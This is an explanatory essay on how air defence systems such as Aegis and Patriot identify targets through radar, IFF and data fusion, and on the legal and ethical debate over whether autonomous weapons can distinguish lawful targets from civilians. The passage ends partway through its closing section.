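# Can Sensors and Data Fusion Reliably Tell Military Targets Apart? Aegis, Patriot and Autonomous Weapons

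## How a weapon system decides what an object is

Combat identification means working out what a detected object is and whose side it belongs to, so that a commander can decide whether to attack it. For a long time soldiers and sailors did this by eye. In the Second World War, radar could detect an aircraft through cloud and darkness, well beyond the distance at which anyone could recognise it. Guided missiles later made it possible to attack from beyond that distance too. Air defence crews now depend on sensors and software for most of what they know about a target.

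Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from two American systems. Aegis is a shipboard system whose radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Patriot is a ground-based system with a radar of similar capacity and a control station that typically has three operators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). An Aegis crew misidentified and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot crews did the same to a British and an American jet in 2003. The record is no better on the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), written for the U.S. Congress, counted 35 friendly-fire deaths among the 148 Americans killed in combat in the 1991 Gulf War.

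### From an echo to a target

A jet 60 kilometres from a radar is descending towards an airfield. The radar sends out a pulse of radio waves, which travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, and an echo comes back 400 microseconds later. The delay gives the jet's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. On radars of the Aegis and Patriot type, the beam also gives the jet's angle above the horizon, which is used with the distance to calculate its height. A shift in the echo's frequency can show how fast the jet is approaching. Engineers can estimate the errors in all these measurements. But hills, rain and birds return echoes too, and the processor keeps only those that stand out from the background, so detection already involves a judgement about what to ignore.

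A single radar echo does not show where an object has been, so the computer joins successive detections into a track, the record it keeps of one moving object. If two detections are ten seconds and 2.3 kilometres apart, the track shows a speed of 230 metres a second. This assumes that both echoes came from the same aircraft, which may be false. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) describes an aircraft that a surveillance radar has followed since it took off from an enemy airfield, which is about the best evidence of identity there is. If the aircraft then flies close to a friendly one, or behind a mountain, the radar may lose it. When a distinct echo reappears, it does not show where the aircraft came from.

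The system next classifies the track, which means deciding what kind of object it is. For the descending jet, the computer compares its speed, height, heading and rate of descent with stored criteria. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry into one of the 2003 shootdowns, reports that Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a coded radio query. The system thus infers what an object is from how it behaves, and a jet descending to land can briefly behave somewhat like a missile. The missing reply is also an odd criterion for classification, because it bears on whose the object is and only indirectly on what it is.

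Identification labels an object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and is usually harder than working out the object's type. An analyst studying photographs of vehicles parked deep inside enemy territory can assume they belong to the enemy and only needs to establish their type. A gunner may see clearly that the object ahead is a truck but not know whose it is.

A person or program must then decide whether to fire. The range, the available weapon and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when a force may shoot) all affect the decision. *Avoiding Fratricide* found that very few friendly-fire incidents came from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all of them, people deliberately aimed at what turned out to be the wrong target, and correct information at any one step could have stopped them.

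### Identification friend or foe

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator sends a radio signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. The interrogator is usually mounted on the radar antenna and points in the same direction. It transmits on 1,030 megahertz, and the transponder replies in all directions on 1,090 megahertz. The interrogating station then matches the reply to a radar echo by direction and timing. This match is another inference, and it is less reliable when several aircraft fly close together.

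In the older modes, the question is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them determines what kind of reply the transponder sends. A gap of 3 microseconds means Mode 1, 5 means Mode 2 and 8 means Mode 3. The reply opens and closes with framing pulses 20.3 microseconds apart. Between them are up to twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹², or 4,096, possible codes. According to *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, Mode 1 indicates a general identity or mission and uses only 32 codes, while Mode 2 indicates a particular airframe or ship. Mode 3 is the same as the civilian Mode A, which air traffic controllers use to follow airliners, and a further mode, C, reports altitude.

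None of these modes is encrypted. An enemy can record or guess a valid reply and send it (spoofing). An enemy can also transmit the question and locate friendly aircraft from their replies. Military aircraft also use Mode 3, so a Mode 3 reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian.

The American answer was Mode 4, which dates from the 1960s. Its query consists of four synchronisation pulses, then up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. The transponder checks the data against a secret key and ignores any query that fails. It answers a valid query with three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) gives 30 June 2020 as the Pentagon's deadline for converting all systems to Mode 4's successor, Mode 5. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists the improvements: stronger encryption, a new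 waveform, and a random delay that keeps the replies of neighbouring aircraft from overlapping. It also describes a "lethal interrogation", a last query just before weapon release that the target's transponder answers even when its crew has left it in standby. In the 2013 exercise behind that assessment, neither Patriot nor Aegis could yet fully use this feature.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend. Silence is much harder to read, because so many different things produce it:

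- The aircraft is an enemy.
- It is neutral or civilian, and carries no military encryption at all.
- Its transponder has failed. The British inquiry found that some power failures in the Tornado's IFF might trigger no warning in the cockpit.
- Its crew has switched the transponder off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they did so as soon as they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a query would reveal them.
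- An enemy is jamming the signal, or the aircraft's angle hides its antenna.
- The fault lies with the questioner. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

*Avoiding Fratricide* therefore calls cooperative systems of this kind "really just friend identifiers". The Navy manual says that an aircraft that does not respond counts as either "unknown" or "hostile", depending on the rules in force, since the radio provides no further information. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* notes that when one side controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly.

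### Recognition without a reply

Positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile has to come from other sources. The simplest is its position and movement. Commanders may close a strip of airspace to friendly aircraft except along set corridors, so that missile crews can treat anything else in the strip as an enemy. They must move the corridors often, because an enemy who watches the traffic soon finds them. This method depends on every friendly pilot being correctly briefed and navigating accurately.

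Radar emissions also help identify an object. Each type of radar transmits at characteristic frequencies, with its own pulse shape and repetition rate, and a passive receiver can compare the signals it picks up with a library of known radars. This can identify the type of radar an aircraft carries, but only if the pilot has it switched on.

A radar echo can also indicate what type of engine a jet has. Some of the waves enter the jet's air intakes and bounce off the engine's spinning blades, which shifts their frequency in a pattern that depends on the engine. Using this pattern to identify aircraft, a technique called jet engine modulation, should at least separate fighters from transports, whose fans are larger and slower. But the pattern identifies only the engine. The Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport use versions of the same engine, while some F-16 fighters have different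 engines from others. The technique also works only from suitable angles.

High-resolution radar is meant to identify an aircraft by its shape. An ordinary pulse lasting a microsecond is 300 metres long, so a whole aircraft shows up as one blob. A pulse of a few nanoseconds is only a metre or two long and can pick out separate reflecting surfaces, which software compares with a catalogue of known aircraft. The catalogue must cover every relevant aircraft from every angle, because a side view looks nothing like a head-on view. Even then, some types resemble each other from the front. NATO's *Non-Cooperative Air Target Identification Using Radar* (1998) still called rapid and reliable identification at maximum range "a challenging problem".

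Even perfect recognition of an object's type may not establish who owns it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France.

### Combining the evidence

The American armed services agreed by the early 1990s that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy aircraft. The usual response is data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an early example called SAGE, an American air defence network of the late 1950s. It took in reports from many radars and generated tracks automatically, but left the order to engage to its operators. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text, describes a similar system on a modern ship, which combines detections from the ship's own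 radars, emission receivers and IFF into composite tracks and then ranks the threats.

Data links let a crew receive identifications from other ships, aircraft and batteries, including identifications its own sensors could not have made. Patriot batteries of the early 1990s could not prove on their own that an aircraft was hostile and depended on higher headquarters to do so. Incompatible message formats can limit this sharing. In the 2013 exercise, some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, the main military data link, because they had not all adopted the same version of the message standard.

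Before the computer can use one report to support another, it has to decide whether both concern the same object, a step called track correlation. Suppose two radars place an aircraft 500 metres apart along some line, and each has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 300 metres. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between two reports on one aircraft is √(300² + 300²), or about 424 metres. A 500-metre gap is therefore unremarkable, and the computer may merge the tracks. But if a second jet is flying 600 metres from the first radar's report, that gap is also unremarkable, and the computer cannot tell which jet is which from position alone. Height, heading and the next few detections may resolve the ambiguity. A wrong match can give one aircraft's identity to another, which is one reason extra sensors do not always help.

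### Automatic target recognition

Weapons that carry cameras, thermal imagers or imaging radars can pass their images to automatic target recognition (ATR) software, which finds and classifies possible targets. Most current versions are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with very many adjustable values, called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it, for example, as "tank", "lorry" or "bus". They run these images through the network, which produces a score for every label.

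If a picture shows a tank and the network gives "tank" 0.6 and "lorry" 0.4, a formula turns the score for the correct label into a penalty, commonly its negative logarithm. Here the penalty is about 0.51, whereas a score of 0.99 would have given 0.01. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and test the network on labelled images that they had kept out of the training.

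The trained network links patterns of pixels to labels statistically, and these may not be the links a person would use. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on sand, sand may raise the score for "tank". In a common design the scores must also add up to one, so an object of a kind missing from the training set still receives a label from the list. The labels usually name types of object, so a network that labels something a tank has classified it but has not determined whose tank it is.

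### How sure is sure enough?

The last step in the chain is a decision based on evidence of varying quality, and it can go wrong in two ways. In a false positive, the system declares a friendly, civilian or nonexistent object a hostile target. In a missed attack, it lets a real attacker through. The invented numbers below show how the two errors are connected. In this example, software gives every track a hostility score. The scores of 1,000 hostile aircraft cluster around 70 and those of 1,000 other aircraft around 30, each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

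| Fire at scores above | False positives, of 1,000 other aircraft | Missed attacks, of 1,000 hostile aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 252 | 23 |
| 50 | 91 | 91 |
| 60 | 23 | 252 |
| 70 | 4 | 500 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the sensors or software must reduce the overlap between the groups. With a standard deviation of 10, for example, a threshold of 50 would give 23 errors of each kind instead of 91.

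The best threshold for firing depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *M* the harm from letting an attacker through and *F* the harm from shooting down something else. The average harm is *p* × *M* from holding fire and (1 − *p*) × *F* from firing, so firing does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 10 per cent if letting an attacker through is nine times as bad as shooting down something else, and 90 per cent if the reverse is true.

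*Avoiding Fratricide* describes the same reasoning in practice. An aircraft carrier is so valuable that during hostilities the Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless the aircraft can show that it is friendly or at least no threat. Fighters defending a wide area can let a doubtful aircraft pass because there are other defences behind them, so they assume that it may be friendly until positive evidence suggests otherwise. A tank crew's situation is more like the carrier's, because the tank that shoots first usually wins.

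People also shift the threshold without meaning to. In training exercises, an air defence unit that had just been attacked was much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Mistaken attacks between tanks became rarer as the range shortened, but were very common again at the closest ranges, where crews could see best and were under the most stress.

### Who gives the order

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the system classifies and identifies tracks, sends the IFF queries and recommends an action, but does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, Patriot therefore fires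 only in automatic mode. The advantage of automatic mode is speed, and Hawley considers the interception of ballistic missiles too complex and too fast for direct human control at each step. The US Army no longer uses automatic mode because of friendly-fire incidents, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Patriot retains it.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This wording follows the Pentagon's 2012 policy, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. The Department of Defense replaced that policy with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A Patriot in automatic mode fits the description, even if an operator is watching and could intervene. There is no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the American one is under revision. CSIS's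 *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, and argues that the definition should also cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets.

### The rule of distinction

Whether a person or a machine selects the target, the law of war's rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and combatants gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the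 Protocol requires the attacker to assume that they are. Sensors and IFF do not sort objects into these legal categories. A coded reply can show that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that fails to reply may be a bomber or an airliner. Similarly, a sensor may correctly recognise a lorry without showing whether it is carrying shells or flour.

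## Three views on whether weapons can discriminate without human help

Roboticists, lawyers and governments have argued for nearly twenty years about whether a machine could tell lawful targets from civilians by itself. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the campaign group Human Rights Watch think machines cannot do it well enough to be trusted. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually do it better than soldiers, and the lawyer Michael Schmitt and the military analyst Larry Lewis defend parts of his argument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body widely seen as the guardian of the law of war, holds that the answer depends on the target and the setting. American policy is based on a similar idea, but its rules are much looser.

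Part of the disagreement comes from people picturing different weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch start from much the same definition as the Pentagon, one that covers landmines, missiles that home in on radars, and interceptors that armed forces have used for decades. They argue that many critics tacitly assume something far more sophisticated. The British Ministry of Defence made such an assumption official in its 2017 doctrine, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Britain could then say that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

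The definition matters because the claim that autonomous weapons are unreliable may be true of a robot sent to search houses and false of a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another.

### The case against trusting machines

Sharkey, an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, was writing about the dangers of armed robots by 2007. He set out the technical objection in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare*, a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Robots at the time could detect a human being but tell little else about the person. Sharkey argued that besides better cameras, a programmer would need a definition of "civilian" that a computer could apply, and the law does not supply one. Additional Protocol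 I defines civilians only as people who do not belong to certain listed groups of combatants. Even with a usable definition, a machine would lack the common sense and situational awareness that soldiers rely on when appearances mislead. Sharkey allowed that machines might manage limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but he suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable".

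Some of this is now out of date. Neural networks routinely find and label people in ordinary photographs, and large language models can describe a scene and suggest what the people in it are doing and why. It is no longer safe to say that machines have no common-sense reasoning at all. The problem of definition has changed less. A network does not need a written definition of a fighter if it has enough labelled examples to learn from, but somebody has to label them. A person labelling a picture of a man holding a rifle at the edge of a field may not know whether the man is a fighter or a farmer, and more pictures of the same sort would not help.

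Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. It published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2012, two days before the date on the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* argues that when fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians, as they often did in the wars of the time, a soldier has to judge what people intend. People show their intentions through tone of voice, expression and posture, and the report argues that understanding these signs properly requires emotions. Its example is a frightened mother who runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might register only two armed people and a third running towards it.

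The claim that recognising an emotion requires having one is doubtful. Everything the soldier uses in this example can be seen or heard, including the mother's shouting and the size of the children. Software might learn to connect such signs with harmless intentions without feeling anything, just as it can learn to connect a shadow with a tumour. Testing is needed to find out whether it could do so through dust, at 300 metres, among people whose gestures were rare in its training data, though soldiers also get such cases wrong.

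A better version of the argument is that people in a war zone do strange things for reasons nobody anticipated, and no set of training examples will include them all. A soldier in an unfamiliar situation can still ask what he would be doing in the other person's place. Critics doubt that a machine has an equally good way to handle situations unlike its training data. This argument does not depend on emotions, and good performance on familiar images does not refute it. It is weaker if the weapon operates only where strange situations are rare.

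Human Rights Watch also treats emotion as a safeguard, because soldiers sometimes refuse out of pity to fire on civilians, even when ordered to, and a machine would not refuse. Arkin sees soldiers' emotions as a danger, because soldiers also kill civilians in anger. Both arguments are about how a soldier or machine acts once it knows, or could know, who it is aiming at, so they have little bearing on whether a machine can recognise a civilian.

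Critics also raise a moral objection, which would stand even if the technology worked. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) describes image recognition as "brittle" and apt to fail unpredictably, but its more fundamental concern is that autonomous weapons replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that began work in 2013, calls treating people as data in this way "digital dehumanisation". L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* reports that humanitarian agencies are concerned about the loss of human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility. According to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the UN and the ICRC issued a joint appeal describing the autonomous targeting of people as a moral line that no one should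 cross.

No accuracy figure can answer this objection, because someone who holds it would also object to a machine that never made a mistake. Sharkey and Human Rights Watch share the moral concern, but their claims about discrimination are predictions of what machines can do, which evidence could prove wrong. Campaigners often make both arguments together, which can give the mistaken impression that a good enough test result would settle the matter for them, or that no test result could be relevant.

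### A claim about today's AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much narrower claim in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published in February 2026. He wrote that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Its contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon now wanted the company to accept "any lawful use", and Amodei refused, giving the models' unreliability as his reason for excluding fully autonomous weapons.

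Sharkey could agree with that sentence, but the rest of the statement is more favourable to autonomous weapons. Amodei described the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine as vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon had not accepted. He also said that fully autonomous weapons cannot match the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight, and that they need guardrails that do not yet exist. These are reasons to wait, but they do not imply that machines will never be able to discriminate.

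The claim also applies only to general-purpose models as they were in February 2026, and newer ones would need a fresh assessment. It does not cover the narrower software in a missile seeker or an air defence radar, which works quite differently and which armed forces have long used. Anthropic presumably knows its models' weaknesses better than outsiders do, but its statement gives no test results, so a reader cannot tell how far short the models fell or on which tasks.

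In February and March, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Amodei had already mentioned in his statement threats to label the company a supply chain risk and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. The government did blacklist the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

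President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, also bears on future disputes of this kind. According to a Small Wars Journal summary (2026), it requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, and directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy. It also calls for reliable and controllable AI and keeps commanders personally accountable. The memorandum moves the decision about whether a model is good enough for a weapon away from the company that built it. Neither the blacklisting nor the memorandum shows whether Amodei was right about reliability.

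### The case that machines could do better

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), and an article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thought robots should be compared with human soldiers, some of whom commit atrocities and many of whom make honest mistakes under stress. He did not expect a robot to be "perfectly ethical".

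His strongest argument is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who waits to be sure about an approaching figure may be killed, so soldiers fire on weak evidence. An army can program a robot to hold fire until the identification is certain, and accept losing some robots. The earlier formula for how sure a shooter should be, *F* / (*F* + *M*), gives the size of the effect. Suppose that shooting a civilian (*F*) and losing a soldier (*M*) each count as 10 units of harm. The threshold is then 10 / 20, or 50 per cent. If only a robot worth half a unit is at risk, the threshold rises to 10 / 10.5, or about 95 per cent.

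This holds only when an attacker could destroy nothing but the robot itself. A Patriot battery protects troops and cities, and an automatic gun on a ship protects the crew, so in both cases *M* stays large whether or not a person fires the weapon. Armed forces have automated most in those settings. The argument fits a robot on patrol much better. It also assumes that the robot estimates its own certainty accurately. If the software gives a farmer with a hoe a 99 per cent score as a target, raising the threshold to 95 per cent does not prevent the robot from firing at him.

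Arkin also argues that a machine has no anger or desire for revenge. It can take in more information from more sources before it acts, and may eventually have sensors better than human eyes and ears. It could also watch the soldiers it works with and report their crimes. Machines, he says, would not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into a story they already believe. Investigators linked this tendency to the Aegis crew's mistake in 1988. But tracking software that has assigned the wrong identity to an aircraft may also keep it until something forces a change.

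Arkin's group also built a prototype of the control software, which he called an ethical governor. When another part of the robot's program proposes an attack, the governor checks it against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement before the weapon can fire. It blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or that no order or rule requires, so the default is to hold fire. If an attack passes both checks, the governor estimates the damage to surrounding people and buildings and searches for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. One simulated test drew on a 2006 case in which American forces held back from striking Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery in Afghanistan. The simulated drone found its targets inside a protected zone, and the governor blocked the attack.

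The simulation showed that software can apply a prohibition once it has the relevant facts. But the program already contained the information that the place was a cemetery and the people were Taliban, so the drone did not have to work this out. The governor depends on accurate labels, and its critics' main complaint is about how a machine would produce them. Arkin was fairly cautious. He proposed such robots for narrow missions, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, alongside soldiers and in wars between states, and he supported a moratorium on deployment as an alternative to a ban.

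Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, replied to Human Rights Watch in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He mainly argued that *Losing Humanity* had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is lawful. On the issue of discrimination, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective. A weapon that could not tell a civilian from a soldier might still be lawful against a tank formation in an empty desert, or against warships far from shipping routes, because there would be no civilians for it to confuse with the target. The commander would have done much of the discriminating beforehand by choosing the place and time.

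He also used the duty to take precautions as an argument against the critics. That duty requires an attacker to choose the weapon likely to do least harm to civilians from those available that would achieve the same military result. If an autonomous weapon ever became the most discriminating option, a commander might be obliged to use it, and an advance ban would make civilians less safe. The same duty would forbid using the autonomous weapon wherever a human-operated one would do less harm to civilians.

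Schmitt's argument is a persuasive reply to a ban on every autonomous weapon, but it does not show what machines can recognise, because his examples work by removing the hard part of the problem. It also does not explain how a commander could know, before a war, that one weapon will harm fewer civilians than another.

Lewis draws on the record of human mistakes, having studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for years before he wrote *Redefining Human Control* (2018) for CNA, an American military research organisation. People misidentified targets while fully in control of the trigger, so that control does not by itself protect civilians. Lewis argues that effective safeguards are spread throughout the process, from gathering intelligence to checking the scene just before a strike, and that AI could strengthen them. In later work, he and Andrew Ilachinski suggested software that warns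 a crew when new people enter the target area after a strike is approved, when the vehicle on the screen may no longer be the one the crew had been following, or when a building carries a protective emblem such as a red cross.

These proposals require much less of the software than an autonomous weapon would. A false alarm from a warning tool causes a delay or a missed strike, and if the tool gives no warning, the crew still has its other checks. Such a tool would be well worth having even if it caught only half of all mistakes, whereas a weapon that identified only half of the civilians in its path would be disastrous. Lewis therefore makes a strong case for AI in targeting, but it gives only indirect support to the idea that a weapon could discriminate without people. The US delegation made a similar argument in a paper on the humanitarian benefits of such technology, submitted to the Geneva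 talks in 2018.

### Reliable for some targets in some places

Schmitt's desert and Arkin's narrow missions suggest a position between trust and refusal, and the ICRC has tried to write one into law. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes the proposal that the organisation adopted in 2021. States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would also ban those that apply force directly to people. All others would remain legal under restrictions on:

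- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles
- how long, over how large an area and on what scale the weapon may operate
- the situations in which it may operate, for example only where no civilians are present
- human supervision, including the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

The proposal addresses two kinds of unpredictability. First, a weapon's workings may be obscure, as when nobody can foresee how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar object. Second, a weapon's effects can be unpredictable even if its workings are simple. Engineers understand a landmine completely, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it. The ICRC (2026) emphasises this second kind in its latest position paper. Once activated, the weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches a general "target profile",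 so the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck". A better recogniser would reduce that uncertainty but not remove it, because the profile describes a type of object and the user does not know which objects of that type will turn up.

Limits on time and area control the surroundings in which a weapon operates. Suppose two civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of a district every hour. A weapon that searches 5 square kilometres for half an hour will encounter about 5 of them. One that searches 200 square kilometres for ten hours will encounter about 4,000, and by the end its operator's knowledge of the area will be ten hours out of date. The same recogniser can be acceptable in the first case and dangerous in the second. Supporters of this approach only need to find situations that require few of the judgements a soldier makes, rather than show that machines can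 make all of them.

The ban on targeting people has both a moral and a practical basis. The law protects a soldier who raises his hands to surrender, whereas a tank's status does not change when its crew is frightened. But people and objects are hard to separate, because most military objects have people in or near them. An armoured carrier full of soldiers could count as an object under the proposal, while the same soldiers on foot would be off limits. Arkin could also object that such a ban rules out robots that might perform better than frightened infantrymen.

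The other ban is also open to dispute. When the proposal came out, Paul Scharre of CNAS told Defense One (2021) that he expected the debate to turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon". Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, and the proposal sets no numerical limit. Even so, it has attracted groups that once seemed to want more. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the same combination of two bans and a set of controls. The rules the campaign wants are now closer to the ICRC's than its name suggests.

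### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also treats reliability as dependent on the weapon and its use. It does not ban any category of autonomous weapon, including those aimed at people. The January 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have explained that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and that it does not mean manual control of the weapon. A person who decides where, when and why to use a weapon may be exercising enough judgement even if the weapon picks its own targets.

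The main safeguards are testing and review. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. If the system changes after testing, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. According to the FAS account, the original 2012 version listed possible causes of failure ranging from human error and software faults to lost communications and enemy cyberattacks, so the Pentagon did not assume that a weapon with a good recogniser would be safe.

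The most important exemption from this senior review covers human-supervised systems, such as Patriot and the Phalanx gun, that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects, not people. The exemption implies a judgement that these cases are easier because the targets are objects, a person is watching, and there is little time to do anything else. These systems also have the longest record of use, so the judgement can be checked against what happened.

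The directive differs from the ICRC's position mainly in letting the department that wants the weapon decide whether the tests are good enough. The department can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The ICRC wants fixed legal limits that would apply even to a government satisfied with its own tests. Which approach is wiser depends heavily on whether testing can show how a weapon will behave in war.

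NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego, worried by the pace, wrote to the defense secretary on 12 June to ask what would protect American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing, sped up deployment or reduced the room for human judgement (Gallego, 2026). An opinion article in the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the new version as unwritten. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since. Meanwhile, demand for such weapons is growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to have the new command in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

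### What the Geneva conference agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and some kinds of mine. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and many states hoped it would start formal treaty negotiations.

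The conference ended on 21 November by instructing an existing group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia were the main opponents of a treaty mandate, according to JURIST, a legal news service. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

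Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives a detailed, pro-treaty account of the final days. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its key terms were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Another disputed passage would have had the protocol mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Supporters then gave up one element after another, hoping for an agreement. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included an offer to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone.

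The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. Three days later its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control", as the speech's title put it (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

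The outcome is weak evidence of which side is right about the technology. A government may oppose a treaty because it believes that machines will discriminate well, or because it wants the weapons either way, and the consensus rule lets two states outweigh a large majority. But the dispute over "clarify" and "where necessary" does reflect a real disagreement about whether existing rules are enough. New prohibitions add little if careful testing and responsible commanders can keep autonomous weapons within those rules. But if weapons will regularly meet situations that no test anticipated, existing rules on how to use them may not be enough, because the people applying them will not know what the weapon is going to do.

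In 2026 the experts agreed on a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator, resulting in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood note that this is still very broad. A purely defensive system could qualify, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people.

### The questions of fact

Evidence cannot settle whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill. It can help with the other disagreements, which come down to the following questions:

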